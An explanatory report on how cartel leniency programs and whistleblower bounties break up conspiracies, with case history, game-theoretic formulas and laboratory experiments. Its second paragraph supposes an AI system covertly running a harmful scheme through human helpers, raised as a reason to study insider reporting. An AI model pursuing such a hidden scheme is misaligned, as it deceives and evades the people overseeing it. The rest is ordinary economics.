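# Leniency Programs and Whistleblower Rewards as Ways to Break Up Conspiracies

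## How secret collusion holds together, and the laws that reward betrayal

Governments use leniency programs and whistleblower rewards to induce insiders to expose secret wrongdoing. A cartel is a secret agreement among competing firms to fix prices, rig bids or divide markets. A leniency program is a standing promise to cancel or cut the penalties of a cartel member that reports the cartel, with the best terms for the first to do so. A whistleblower reward, or bounty, is money paid to a person whose information leads to a penalty or a recovery, usually a percentage of it. Authorities use leniency mainly against price-fixing and bounties mainly against fraud. Both rely on insiders because they are usually the people who can prove a conspiracy.

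The idea now comes up in AI safety because an AI system carrying out a harmful scheme might need people to do some of the work, and those people would have evidence of the scheme even if they didn't understand it. No known study has tested whether amnesty or rewards would persuade them to report it, so any conclusions about them drawn from cartel and fraud cases are inferences.

### Why a conspiracy needs more than profit

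Suppose two firms agree to stop undercutting each other. Both will earn more if both keep their word, but either would earn even more by secretly offering a big customer a discount while the other sticks to the agreed price. The other firm cannot sue, because no court enforces a contract to break the law. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that this makes cartels inherently unstable. Members have to police the agreement themselves, mainly by threatening to answer cheating with a price war. Because that threat depends on future dealings, cartels tend to be long relationships rather than single acts.

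Economists say a conspiracy must meet two conditions to hold together. Under the participation constraint, taking part must leave a member better off than staying out, after allowing for the risk of punishment. Under the incentive constraint, keeping to the agreement must leave a member better off than betraying it, if the others keep to it. An authority therefore needs to break only one of the two. The economist Spagnolo argues in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* that the incentive constraint is much easier to break, and that it can fail at penalties far too low to make the cartel unprofitable.

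Policing a cartel makes it an easy target, because members have to meet, compare figures and check up on one another, and in doing so each collects evidence against the rest. Unlike a lone thief, a price-fixer cannot avoid witnesses, since the scheme works only if the partners watch one another. Each member therefore fears that a partner will betray first, even where it would be profitable for all to stay loyal.

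The auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's went through all of these stages in the 1990s. According to the Department of Justice's *Sotheby's and Former Top Executive Agree to Plead Guilty to Price Fixing* (2000), they together controlled more than 90 percent of the world's auction business. They competed for sellers by charging them lower commissions, which became very damaging when the art market collapsed in 1990. Sotheby's net profit fell from $113 million in 1989 to $3.9 million in 1991.

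In *Anatomy of the Rise and Fall of a Price-Fixing Conspiracy*, Ashenfelter and Graddy (2005) reconstruct what came next, largely from evidence at the criminal trial. The two chairmen began meeting over breakfast in 1993. Their chief executives, Christopher Davidge of Christie's and Diana Brooks of Sotheby's, worked out the details. For one meeting, Davidge flew from London to New York by Concorde, sat with Brooks in her parked car for two hours, and caught the 12:30 flight home. Under the plan, each house would publish a fixed schedule of sellers' commissions and refuse to negotiate.

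Christie's published its rates first, in March 1995. Before Sotheby's followed, while its rates were still negotiable, it won a jewelry consignment worth nearly $10 million. Davidge allegedly feared that Brooks had double-crossed him, and he had nobody to complain to. Sotheby's announced very similar rates on April 13, and the agreement held for almost two years, while the houses exchanged customer information to check that neither was cheating.

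Then the market recovered, and cheating became more profitable. Early in 1997 Sotheby's offered to waive its commission on a collection of Impressionist pictures from the Loeb estate. Christie's found out when the estate's representatives asked it to match the offer. Christie's responded with a large donation to the Loeb family's foundation, a kind of inducement the two houses had also agreed to give up.

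Davidge had kept detailed records. The Justice Department sent subpoenas to both houses in May 1997, but the investigation seemed likely to come to nothing. In late 1999 Christie's lawyers questioned its staff while preparing the company's response and found proof of the conspiracy. In January 2000 Christie's traded that proof for amnesty. On October 5, 2000, the department announced that Sotheby's would plead guilty and pay a $45 million criminal fine. A jury later convicted Sotheby's chairman, Alfred Taubman, who spent nearly a year in jail. Christie's paid no criminal fine. The European Commission fined Sotheby's €20.4 million and Christie's nothing, as The Irish Times reported in *European Commission fines Sotheby's for fee fixing*.

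The amnesty spared Christie's a criminal fine but did not protect it from civil claims. Customers sued both houses, and each paid $256 million to settle. Including the criminal fine that only Sotheby's paid, Christie's bill in the United States came to 85 percent of Sotheby's. "Immunity" and "amnesty" both mean full release from a penalty here, and in this case the release did not cover the other costs of confessing.

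### Three families of scheme

Paying informers is much older than antitrust law. In 695, King Wihtred of Kent promised half the fine to anyone who informed on a freeman for working on the Sabbath, according to *Qui Tam*, a report for the US Congress (Doyle, 2021). English statutes later made the practice common and produced professional informers so unpopular that Elizabeth I issued a proclamation to protect them from mobs.

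The surviving American version is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed on March 2, 1863, during the Civil War, amid complaints of gross fraud in the sale of arms to the Army. The Act let any person file a qui tam suit, a lawsuit on the government's behalf, in return for a share of the money recovered, then one half. The person who files is called the relator. Senator Jacob Howard, who managed the bill, described the approach as "setting a rogue to catch a rogue" and told the Senate that it would tempt a conspirator to betray his partners.

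Howard had an accomplice in mind, but he added that others could claim the reward too. An accomplice took part in the scheme and faces a penalty, so release from punishment may be a strong reason to speak. A witness who only saw the scheme, perhaps as an employee, has no penalty to escape and needs another reason to speak, such as money.

In *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide who could claim the reward. The qui tam suit was against electrical contractors around Pittsburgh who had rigged bids on federally funded projects. They averaged the bids each might have made, then one bid the average and the rest bid higher. The relator had neither joined the scheme nor witnessed it, and the government said he had taken his information from its own indictment of the contractors. He stood to receive half of a $315,000 judgment. The Court let the suit stand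 because the Act allowed "any person" to sue and Howard had said that the reward was not for conspirators alone. Justice Jackson dissented because he thought Congress had never meant to enrich a busybody who brought no new fraud to light.

Congress later narrowed the Act, which the Los Angeles Times (1986) described as heavily diluted. In 1986 Congress strengthened it again and raised the incentives for relators. The Act now has a first-to-file bar, which stops a second relator from bringing a copycat suit while the first is pending, and a relator who relies on public information must be its original source. The Act also limits what a relator who planned or initiated the fraud can collect, and excludes one who is convicted for it. Howard's rogue can still collect a reward within those limits, but the typical relator is now a witness.

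The Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department announced its first cartel leniency policy in 1978, more than a century after Howard's speech. Under that policy, the Division might spare a company that confessed before an investigation began. A company that came forward had to hand over proof of its own crime with no guarantee of leniency, and applications averaged about one a year. The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Chief Announces Two Policy Changes* (1993) replaced the Division's discretion with an assurance that the first company to report before an investigation would escape criminal charges if it met the conditions, as would the directors, officers and employees who confessed with it. A company that came forward after an investigation had begun could also qualify, on stricter terms. Applications rose to about two a month, though Ashenfelter and Graddy note that criminal fines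 also went up in the late 1990s.

In 1994 the Division added a separate policy for individuals who approach it without their employer. Companies then had to race their own managers, as well as their rivals, to report first.

The European Commission adopted leniency in 1996, and its experience was similar to the American one. Its first program left the size of the fine reduction uncertain, and few firms applied. In 2002 the Commission made immunity almost automatic for the first firm to report a cartel that the Commission was not yet investigating, and Spagnolo estimates that the rate of applications rose roughly tenfold. In 2006 it added a marker system, which lets a firm hold its place in line while it gathers evidence (European Commission, *Commission adopts revised Leniency Notice to reward companies that report cartels*, 2006).

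The two programs differ on latecomers. The American one has a strict first-in rule, which gives the whole benefit to the first to report. In Europe the first gets full immunity, but according to the European Commission's *Leniency* page, firms that bring significant new evidence later can also get reductions: 30 to 50 percent of the fine for the next one, 20 to 30 percent for the one after, and up to 20 percent for the rest. The programs also differ on ringleader exclusion, a rule that denies the benefit to whoever led or originated the scheme. The American program has had such a rule. Since 2002 the Commission has accepted ringleaders who did not force others to join.

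Prosecutors everywhere have long traded mercy for testimony. Spagnolo argues that leniency programs were new because they make a public offer, on known terms, to people nobody yet suspects, while a plea bargain is a private deal with a suspect the authorities have already caught. He thinks the programs most resemble Italy's public offers to members of the Sicilian Mafia and the Red Brigades, a terrorist group.

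The newest of the three families belongs to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of US securities markets. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 directs the SEC to pay individuals a percentage of the money collected when they voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful action with sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower took part in the misconduct, but it cut only four awards for that reason in fiscal year 2025, when it made awards to 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The SEC has no strict first-in rule, and several people can share an award. It does consider timing, though, and cut eight awards that year because the whistleblower had waited too long.

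| Scheme | What it offers | To whom | Usual reporter | Does being first matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act (1863, strengthened 1986) | Money | Mostly individuals | Witness | Yes: a later copycat suit cannot proceed |
| Cartel leniency (US 1978 and 1993; EU 1996, 2002 and 2006) | Release from a penalty | Firms; in the US, individuals too | Accomplice | Yes: all or most of the benefit goes to the first |
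| SEC program (2010) | Money | Individuals | Witness | Partly: the information must be original, and delay can shrink the award |

These boundaries have started to become less clear. Since May 2025 the Antitrust Division has also offered rewards to people who report cartels, and Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) gives the first payment as $1 million. In October 2026 the Department of Justice followed with its *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), which offers cash for tips on criminal fraud. Britain has been slower to pay informants, but Hodge's *UK backs SFO proposal to reward whistleblowers to curb economic crimes* (2026) reports that it is asking for views on rewards for people whose information leads to a corporate conviction.

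### Detection, collapse and deterrence

Leniency and reward programs have three goals, which officials tend not to separate when they judge success by rising reports and fines. Detection means that the authority learns of a conspiracy it did not know about. Collapse means that an existing conspiracy stops operating, whether because its members lose trust in one another or because the authority has caught them. Deterrence means that people who would have conspired never start. The European Commission says its own program achieves all three. Spagnolo ranks deterrence far above the others because it can reach many more cartels than any authority could prosecute, and it spares the public both the overcharge and the cost of the trial.

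The same scheme can serve one goal well and another badly, as the auction house case shows. American investigators already suspected the houses when Christie's confessed, so in the United States amnesty helped more with proof than with detection. Ashenfelter and Graddy's best guess is that Sotheby's would have escaped conviction without it. In Brussels, the confession did start the investigation, The Independent reported. Amnesty does not seem to have caused the conspiracy's collapse, since the houses had been cheating on each other since 1997 for ordinary commercial reasons. As for deterrence, the assured American offer of amnesty dates from August 1993, only months after the conspiracy began, and nothing at the trial suggested that Brooks or Taubman had considered it.

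Deterrence is also the hardest of the three to measure, because there is no record of cartels that never formed. A jump in convictions after a new leniency program could mean that the authority is catching a larger share of cartels, which should deter others, or that there are more cartels to catch. A program that deterred every cartel would produce no cases, so it would look like a failure if judged by convictions. Spagnolo, who favors leniency programs, wrote of their supposed success: "I believe they are effective, but we don't know it."

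Leniency applications fell in most regions of the world between 2015 and 2021. In *The future of leniency programmes*, a background note for the OECD, Lapenta (2023) judged it too optimistic to conclude that successful enforcement had left fewer cartels to report. Some studies from the EU and the US suggest that the share of cartels escaping detection has stayed high and fairly stable, though those studies rest on strong assumptions.

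## How immunity for the first to report changes a conspirator's calculation

Economists write the participation and incentive constraints as formulas to see how a change in the law affects what a cartel member earns by staying loyal and by betraying its partner. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011) do this for a two-firm cartel in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, and also quantify each member's fear of being betrayed first, which they call the trust problem.

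### The three conditions as formulas

Suppose two firms sell similar products and set their prices each period. Let α be the probability that the authority detects their cartel in any one period without a member's help, and F the fine each firm then pays. Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance that the two will still face each other next period. An income of 100 per period is worth 100/(1 − δ) in total, because it arrives for certain now, with probability δ next period, with probability δ² the period after that, and so on. Economists call firms with a high δ patient.

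The participation constraint compares colluding with never joining. If C is the profit per period from collusion and N the profit from normal competition, it is:

(C − αF) / (1 − δ) ≥ N / (1 − δ)

Both sides have the same divisor, so the condition reduces to C − N ≥ αF, which means the extra profit must at least cover the expected fine. The same reasoning applies to a thief acting alone.

The incentive constraint compares loyalty with betrayal, assuming that the partner stays loyal. A betrayer secretly undercuts the agreed price and earns a larger profit, D, for one period. After that the cartel is over and both firms compete:

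(C − αF) / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δN / (1 − δ) − X

X is the fine the betrayer should still expect for its past part in the cartel, and leniency works by lowering it. Under fines alone, X is positive because the authority may still discover the old agreement. Under leniency, X drops to zero because the betrayer can report the cartel as it undercuts the others. With a bounty, X is negative because the betrayer is paid for reporting.

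The trust problem needs one more quantity: q, the probability a member assigns to its partner's betrayal. Let G be the amount by which loyalty beats betrayal when the partner is loyal, which is the gap between the two sides of the incentive constraint. Let L be the amount by which betrayal beats loyalty when the partner betrays. Staying loyal pays only while:

q < G / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the member's tolerance, the most suspicion it can have and still find it worthwhile to stay loyal. Bigoni and colleagues use the complement, the minimum trust a conspirator needs, and expect fewer cartels to form as that minimum rises.

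A fine mainly tightens the participation constraint. It also tightens the incentive constraint a little if the firms have to meet again to re-form the cartel after a conviction, because a loyal member then risks new fines that a betrayer avoids. If the firms can go on colluding without further illegal contact, a loyal member and a betrayer expect the same fine, so it doesn't affect the choice between loyalty and betrayal.

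If members expect nobody to report, leniency does not change the participation constraint already set by the fine. It does tighten the incentive constraint, because it protects the betrayer from the fine, which Spagnolo has called the protection-from-fines effect. It also worsens the trust problem, because a loyal member whose partner reports is now certain to be fined. A bounty tightens the incentive constraint further by adding to the betrayer's gain.

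### A worked example

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) describes a laboratory experiment in which two firms each pick a price from 0 to 12. When both charge the competitive price of 3, each earns 100 per period. When both charge 9, the most profitable price for the pair, each earns 180. A firm that drops to 7 while its partner stays at 9 earns 296 and leaves the partner with 20. If both drop to 7, each earns 171. The fine is 200, the detection probability is 10%, and the continuation probability is 85%.

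The values below are a new calculation from that table, not published results. The calculation assumes that a detected cartel re-forms immediately and that a betrayal permanently ends collusion.

If both firms stay loyal, each earns 180 per period less an expected fine of 0.1 × 200 = 20, which leaves 160. Staying loyal is therefore worth 160/0.15, or about 1,067. Competing from the outset would be worth 100/0.15, or about 667, so the participation constraint holds easily.

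A firm that betrays a loyal partner earns 296 now and the competitive profit from the next period on, which is worth 0.85 × 667 = 567. Under fines alone, it also risks a fine if the authority finds the defunct cartel. The expected fine is 20 in the current period, and the risk carries over to the next only if the cartel goes undetected and the two firms still face each other. Expected fines therefore total 20/(1 − 0.9 × 0.85), or about 85, and betrayal is worth 296 + 567 − 85 = 778. Leniency removes the expected fines, which raises the value of betrayal to 863. A bounty equal to the fine adds 200, for a total of 1,063, barely below the value of loyalty.

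The tolerance also depends on what happens when the partner betrays. Under fines alone, a firm that stayed loyal then gets 20 + 567 − 85 = 502, while one that also undercut gets 171 + 567 − 85 = 653. The difference, L, is 151. G is 1,067 − 778 = 289, so the tolerance is 289/(289 + 151), or about 66%.

Under leniency, a firm whose partner undercuts and reports it pays the whole fine and ends up with 20 + 567 − 200 = 387. If both firms undercut and report, each has an even chance of being first, so the expected fine is 100 and each gets 638 on average. L, the loss from staying loyal when the partner betrays, therefore rises to 638 − 387 = 251. G, the gain from staying loyal when the partner does too, falls to 204. The tolerance, which is the highest chance of betrayal at which loyalty is still worthwhile, is G/(G + L), so it falls to 204/455, or about 45%. With the bounty, L stays at 251, because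 under the experiment's rules nobody collects when both report at once. G is only 4, so the tolerance falls to 4/255, or about 2%.

| Legal regime | Both loyal | Betray a loyal partner | Stay loyal and be betrayed | Both betray | Tolerance for suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cartel law | 1,200 | 863 | 587 | 738 | 69% |
| Fines alone | 1,067 | 778 | 502 | 653 | 66% |
| Fines with leniency | 1,067 | 863 | 387 | 638 | 45% |
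| Fines with a bounty of 200 | 1,067 | 1,063 | 387 | 638 | 2% |

In each of the last three rows, a loyal cartel is worth 400 more than competition, and a firm that fully trusts its partner should stay loyal. But with the bounty in place, a firm that sees even a one-in-fifty chance of betrayal does better to report first. A scheme can therefore destroy the trust a conspiracy depends on, even if the conspiracy remains profitable.

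The same numbers support Spagnolo's claim that the incentive constraint is easier to break than the participation constraint. With detection at 10%, the fine would have to exceed 800 to make collusion unprofitable. Under leniency, betrayal becomes more profitable than loyalty once the fine exceeds about 506. With a bounty equal to the fine, a fine of about 202 is enough.

Under leniency, the size of the fine matters separately from the chance of paying it. A fine of 1,000 with a detection probability of 2% has the same expected cost per period as a fine of 200 with 10%, but the larger fine cuts the tolerance from 45% to 24% because a betrayed partner pays all of it. Even if the authority never detected anything on its own, a fine of 1,000 with leniency would leave a tolerance of only 34%, compared with 69% with no law. Bigoni and colleagues drew on this for their main hypothesis that, with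 leniency, a fine should deter cartels even when α is zero.

The example simplifies the choice of price, because a firm that expected to be undercut would set its price below 7. If the firm picks the best price for its level of suspicion, the tolerance falls to about 60% under fines alone and 42% under leniency, and stays at 2% with the bounty.

### The race to report

A member's suspicion depends on what it thinks its partner suspects. Under leniency the example's tolerance is 45%, so a firm that has no idea what its partner will do, and therefore assumes a 50% chance of betrayal, should betray. Under fines alone, the same firm should stay loyal. Game theorists call the choice that does better against a 50% chance "risk dominant", and they often treat it as the more likely outcome when both outcomes are stable. By that standard, leniency shifts this cartel's likely outcome from loyalty to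 betrayal, even though both firms would still be better off if both stayed loyal.

The first-in rule widens the gap between each member's interest and the group's. Spagnolo describes this as the reverse of funding a public good, where a government tries to align each person's interest with the group's. He concludes that an authority trying to break a cartel should push these interests as far apart as it can by giving the whole benefit to one firm.

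In practice, an investigation usually sets off the race to apply for leniency. For *Antitrust Leniency with Multi-Product Colluders*, Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti (2013) interviewed defense lawyers who had taken firms through the American program. The lawyers estimated that 80 to 90% of applications come after an investigation has started, excluding those that follow a prosecution over another product. Investigators typically serve subpoenas on all the suspected firms on the same day. Each firm's lawyers ask whether leniency is still available, search the company for evidence and report to the board, and each board knows its rivals' boards are doing the same. When a firm applies before any investigation, the cause is usually internal, such as an employee who overheard something or had just been through antitrust training. A race is then unusual, because the rivals don't know anything has happened.

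The race can also start without a public signal. In real cartels, usually only one firm reports, and no evidence suggests that its partners expected it. Older models predicted instead that either all members would report or none would, because they assumed every member knew how likely the authority was to convict. Harrington, in *Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information*, explains the single report by giving each firm private information about the strength of the authority's case. One firm may have an angry customer that the other doesn't know about. After a raid, each firm knows what investigators took from its own offices but not what they took from its partner's.

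In Harrington's model, a firm may report because it expects to be convicted anyway (the prosecution effect) or because its partner might report first (the pre-emption effect). Suppose a firm puts the chance of conviction at 10% if nobody reports, and would still pay 30% of the full penalty with leniency, perhaps because customers can sue. If it were sure its partner would stay silent, it would stay silent too, since an expected 10% of the penalty is better than a certain 30%. If its partner is going to report, silence costs the full penalty, while reporting costs 65% of it on average, because each firm has an even chance of being first. The firm should report once it puts the chance of its partner reporting above about 36%, even though it thinks the authority's own case is weak.

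That fear can spread even to firms with no bad news. A firm with alarming information reports. A firm with mildly worrying information reports because its partner may have alarming information, and a firm with reassuring information must then consider that its partner may report for either reason. Harrington proves that if leniency waives enough of the penalty, though not necessarily all of it, the only possible outcome in his model is that both firms report, whatever they have learned. If leniency waives too little, however, private information can prevent reporting, because neither firm alone may know enough to be alarmed, even where their pooled information would have persuaded both to confess.

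The two effects also amplify each other. Harrington modeled a program that waives half the penalty and varied how likely the firms thought the authority was to have a strong case. As that estimate rose from 20% to 30% to 40%, the probability of conviction rose from 25% to 40% to 55%. He concludes that an authority should put more resources into prosecution after it introduces leniency, and that after a raid it should not tell each firm what it found at the other. His model begins after the cartel has collapsed, so it explains who confesses but not how many cartels would form.

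Theorists disagree about whether leniency works when the authority has no chance of catching a cartel on its own. Harrington assumes that firms settle on the stable outcome that suits them both, so neither reports if there is no risk of prosecution. Marshall and colleagues also find that leniency works only alongside some independent threat. Bigoni and colleagues think the fear that a partner will report is enough. The disagreement comes largely from differences in what a firm can gain by betraying its partners. In Harrington's model the cartel has already ended, and Marshall and colleagues assume that members detect secret price cuts at once, so a firm that confesses gains only its own safety. In the setting of Bigoni and colleagues, a firm can also take its partner's customers, and it reports to protect itself while doing so. An authority that rarely catches anyone should therefore expect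 leniency to work better where firms can also profit from betrayal.

### When reporting and leniency help the cartel

Besides being a way out of the cartel, reporting can be a punishment that keeps members in line. Suppose a firm undercuts its partner under fines alone, and the partner responds by reporting them both. The betrayer now pays a certain fine of 200, and its payoff falls from 778 to 663, slightly less than it would have earned by never joining the cartel. The victim loses the same additional amount, because its expected fine of 85 also becomes a certain 200. It might accept that loss to take revenge or to build a reputation that deters cheating.

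Bigoni and colleagues argue that the threat is believable only when the fine is low. A cartel member that is undercut loses at most 160 in a period, so few partners would believe that it would respond by bringing a fine of 1,000 on itself. A low fine without leniency may therefore stabilize cartels by giving their members a punishment they could not otherwise impose.

Leniency removes the victim's threat to report a betrayer if the betrayer can report in secret before the victim notices the price cut, because by then nothing remains to report. If the betrayer can't do that, leniency strengthens the threat, since the victim may now report first and pay no fine. Bigoni and colleagues therefore regard the chance to undercut and report at the same time as crucial to how leniency deters collusion.

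*Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) showed that leniency can also make collusion cheaper. In its model, cartel members can collude until an investigation opens, confess together, pay the reduced fines, compete for one period and then collude again. With the figures in the profit table, each member of a silent cartel pays 200 when an investigation is certain to end in conviction. If both members confess and only the first gets immunity, each pays 100 on average and loses 80 in profit during the period of enforced competition, for a total of 180. If everyone who confesses gets immunity, each loses only the 80 in profit.

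A bounty equal to the fine is open to the same abuse. If one member reports by arrangement and the other pays the fine, the pair loses nothing overall, and they can split the bounty afterwards. They would have to trust each other, but the example suggests that an authority should keep the bounty well below the fines it collects.

Motta and Polo still favor leniency for an authority that lacks the resources to deter cartels outright, because confessions interrupt collusion more often and shorten investigations, which frees staff for other cases. They add that an authority with very few resources gets no confessions, because its threat to convict is too weak. In an earlier version of their paper, they found it better to offer leniency to every firm that cooperates than to the first alone, contrary to Spagnolo's advice. They also found that leniency fails completely if the authority offers it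 only before an investigation begins.

Emons (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion*, notes a difference in assumptions that is relevant to this last result. In Motta and Polo's model, the informer starts competing and reports, so it earns no extra profit from leaving the cartel. In Spagnolo's model, the informer undercuts its partner and takes the whole market for a period before reporting, which gives it a reason to confess even when no one is investigating.

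Cartels may not often plan their confessions this way. Emons notes that firms rarely report together and that the saving shrinks as a cartel grows. If only the first firm to report gets immunity, members of a ten-firm cartel still pay 90% of the fine on average. The danger seems greatest with small groups whose members trust one another, particularly where the authority grants leniency to many firms.

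Emons studies how firms' patience affects their response to leniency. In his model firms choose how much to collude, for example by fixing prices in some markets and competing in others. More collusion brings more profit, but it also raises both the fine and the chance of conviction. Firms that value the future highly already limit their collusion for fear of the authority, and a single period of extra profit doesn't tempt them to betray their partners, so leniency doesn't deter them. Where investigations are unlikely and fines are large, leniency can even increase collusion, because firms switch to planned confessions and then collude in every market. Limiting leniency to the period before an investigation removes that danger, but Emons finds that impatient firms collude less when leniency is also available after an investigation begins.

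The worked example shows the same effect. If the continuation probability rises from 85% to 95%, the tolerance rises to 88% under fines alone, 80% under leniency and 76% with the bounty. The bounty, which left almost no room for suspicion at 85%, hardly matters at 95% because a one-time payment of 200 is small compared with the 3,200 that loyalty is worth. A bounty therefore has to be larger when the relationship it is meant to break is more valuable.

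A cartel can also protect itself by keeping evidence out of its members' hands. Marshall and colleagues find that members fear one another less when their partners are less likely to have the documents needed to qualify for leniency. They describe a cartel in organic peroxides, a type of industrial chemical, that used a Swiss consulting firm, AC Treuhand. The firm printed the agreed market shares on pink and red paper, which members could not take off its premises. The precaution eventually failed when two members preparing to apply for leniency got the original 1971 agreement back from AC Treuhand.

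The same researchers describe how firms might sacrifice a minor cartel to protect a major one. When American authorities prosecute a company for fixing the price of one product, they ask whether it is colluding in any others. The company has to answer before investigators have any evidence about the second product. If investigators are unlikely to find that evidence on their own, every member of the second cartel does best to keep quiet. A company that denies the second cartel may also lose the chance to apply for leniency there later, so its partners have less reason to fear that it will report them first. Firms that collude in two products therefore have a reason to let the authorities find the less valuable cartel first, and they might even form a minor cartel for this purpose.

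This strategy works only if the authority seldom uncovers the second cartel by itself, and it is personally risky for whoever answers the question. Kuno Sommer, who worked for the Swiss drug company Roche, falsely denied knowing of a vitamins cartel when prosecutors asked about it during a case over citric acid. Roche later paid a $500 million fine in the United States, and Sommer spent four months in prison. The case shows how valuable the undisclosed cartel can be, though Marshall and colleagues don't suggest that Roche set up the citric acid cartel as a decoy.

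Leniency can weaken the threat of detection it depends on. *Endogenous Antitrust Enforcement in the Presence of a Corporate Leniency Program* (Harrington and Chang, 2012) models an authority with a fixed staff, so every application takes time from pursuing unreported cartels. In the model, the number of cartels can rise if leniency cases take as much work as others and penalties are low. It always falls if leniency cases take little work, or if the authority was catching very few cartels to begin with. The effect also differs between industries. Fragile cartels collapse sooner because their members fear a race to report, while stable ones can last longer because their members mostly feared investigators, who now have less time to pursue them.

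## What laboratory experiments found

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can see every cartel, including those that no authority catches. They can also run the same market under several different laws and compare the results. However, the experiments are less realistic than real markets, because the firms are played by students at computers who earn about €25 each.

### One market under four laws

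The profit table in the worked example comes from an experiment by Bigoni and colleagues. In 2007 they recruited 390 students in Stockholm and Rome, of whom 294 played the four main versions of the game. Each student played under only one set of rules: no cartel law, fines alone, fines with leniency, or fines with a bounty. The students played at least 20 periods in anonymous pairs. After each period there was an 85% chance that the pairs would stay together; otherwise, the computer reshuffled all of them.

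At the start of each period, the computer asked both partners whether they wanted to discuss prices. If both agreed, they had formed a cartel and got 30 seconds to settle on a minimum price by exchanging numbers. This price was not binding. Each then chose a price and, before seeing the partner's, could secretly report the cartel. Once the prices appeared on the screen, either partner could still report the cartel if neither had yet. If neither did, the computer might still detect it.

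The chance of detection, the fine and the reporting terms were the same as in the worked example. The 200-point fine was worth about €1.

| | No cartel law | Fines alone | Fines with leniency | Fines with a bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periods with a cartel in place | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Students outside a cartel who offered to talk | 84% | 57% | 38% | 48% |
| Cartel periods in which a member reported | n/a | 9% | 51% | 94% |
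| Members who undercut the agreed price | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |
| Average price inside cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Average price outside cartels | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Average price overall | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Fines alone cut the share of students who offered to talk from 84% to 57%, a larger drop than we would expect from the worked example. Adding leniency then more than halved the time that cartels were in place.

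Leniency had a larger effect in Rome than in Stockholm. When students in Rome met a new partner, 71% offered to talk under fines alone and 22% under leniency. In Stockholm the figures were 66% and 53%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Under fines alone, almost no students who undercut a partner also reported the cartel, since reporting meant paying the fine. Under leniency, 70% of those who undercut also reported in secret, and with the bounty 90% did. The rate under leniency rose from about 60% in the first five periods to over 90% in the last five, as students learned to use the secret report.

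### Fewer cartels, but high prices

Leniency removed most of the cartels, but customers paid about the same average price as they had with no law against collusion. Fines alone raised the average price slightly. The cartels that survived under either law charged more than those that formed when collusion was legal.

Part of the gap in cartel prices between leniency and fines alone comes from how Bigoni and colleagues classified price wars. Under leniency, a betrayal usually came with a report, which ended the cartel, so they counted the price war that followed as competition. Under fines alone, they still counted the pair as a cartel during the price war, which lowered the average cartel price. Looking only at the periods in which a pair first talked avoids most of this problem. In those periods, cartels still charged more on average under fines alone (7.0) or leniency (6.7) than under no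 law (5.9), and they charged the least with the bounty (5.5).

One possible reason is that the law deterred students who would have agreed to a price only to undercut it. With no law, 27% of students set a price of 4 or less straight after forming their first cartel with a partner, which suggests they had never meant to keep the agreement. Under fines or leniency, about 16% did so. Among the remaining students, 34% chose a price above 7 with no law, compared with 65% under fines alone and 44% under leniency, so something must also have been holding the surviving cartels together.

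Under fines alone, students seem to have reported cartels out of revenge. Those whose partner had undercut them reported the cartel 29% of the time, although they had to pay the fine too. To test whether the threat of being reported kept prices up, Bigoni and colleagues ran an extra version in Rome without the option to report, and the average cartel price there fell from 5.0 to 3.6. In another version, students met a new partner every period and so could gain nothing by disciplining the old one. They still reported cheats 32% of the time, against 20% in the comparable Rome session, which suggests that many people will pay to punish a cheat for its own sake.

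Betrayed members could rarely take this kind of revenge under leniency, because the betrayer had usually reported first. Those cartels held together because a betrayal ended the relationship. Close to 40% of convicted pairs formed a new cartel immediately under fines alone, but pairs almost never did so after a secret report under leniency. A student who broke up a cartel that had held for at least one period went on to earn 119 points a period under leniency, compared with 160 under fines alone. The worked example assumed that betrayal always ends collusion for good, but in the laboratory this was largely true only under leniency. Members of a working cartel therefore had more to lose by cheating under leniency, and fewer of them cheated.

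Only the bounty lowered the average price below its level with no law in place, to 3.97. Bigoni and colleagues call this the competitive level, which slightly overstates the fall because the competitive price was 3. But even pairs outside cartels didn't quite get down to 3 under any law.

More students offered to talk when there was a bounty than under leniency. Most of them did so that they could agree on a price, undercut it, report the cartel and collect the money. Of the 120 cartels that formed, members reported 118 in the first period and one more in the next. The last one held for the pair's remaining seven periods. Pairs formed cartels that kept prices high for at least one period 1.7% of the time with the bounty and 5.3% of the time under leniency.

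No pair of students took turns reporting and collecting the bounty, which is the abuse that critics of bounties fear. But the students could send each other only numbers, which would have made such a scheme hard to arrange.

### A large fine with no chance of detection

In a follow-up with 256 students in Rome, Bigoni and colleagues tried to find out why leniency deters cartels. They reused four sets of results from the earlier experiment and added four versions with a fine of 1,000 points, or €5. In two of these, the authority detected 2% of cartels per period, which left the expected fine unchanged. In the other two, it detected none, so a cartel could be punished only if a member reported it.

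The table gives the share of students who offered to talk when they were not already in a cartel. Some percentages are calculated from the differences that Bigoni and colleagues report.

| Fine and chance of detection | Fines alone | Fines with leniency |
|---|---|---|
| 200 points, 10% | 59% | 34% |
| 1,000 points, 2% | 38% | 25% |
| 1,000 points, 0% | 54% | 28% |

The bottom row matters most because it isolates the effect of distrust. Without detection, leniency worsens the trust problem but leaves the participation and incentive constraints as they were with no law. The share of students who offered to talk was still nearly 50 percentage points lower than with no law, so Bigoni and colleagues attribute much of the drop to distrust.

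Some of the deterrence must have another cause, because fines alone also discouraged students when the authorities could not detect the offense themselves. The instructions for both the fines-only and leniency versions described price talks as illegal, while those for the version with no law did not, which may have discouraged some people. Others may have feared a spiteful partner, since victims of undercutting did report 12.5% of the time. Neither explanation easily accounts for the further gap of 26 points between fines alone and leniency. Students also had good reason to fear being reported. In the leniency version without detection, all 20 who undercut a partner reported the cartel at the same moment.

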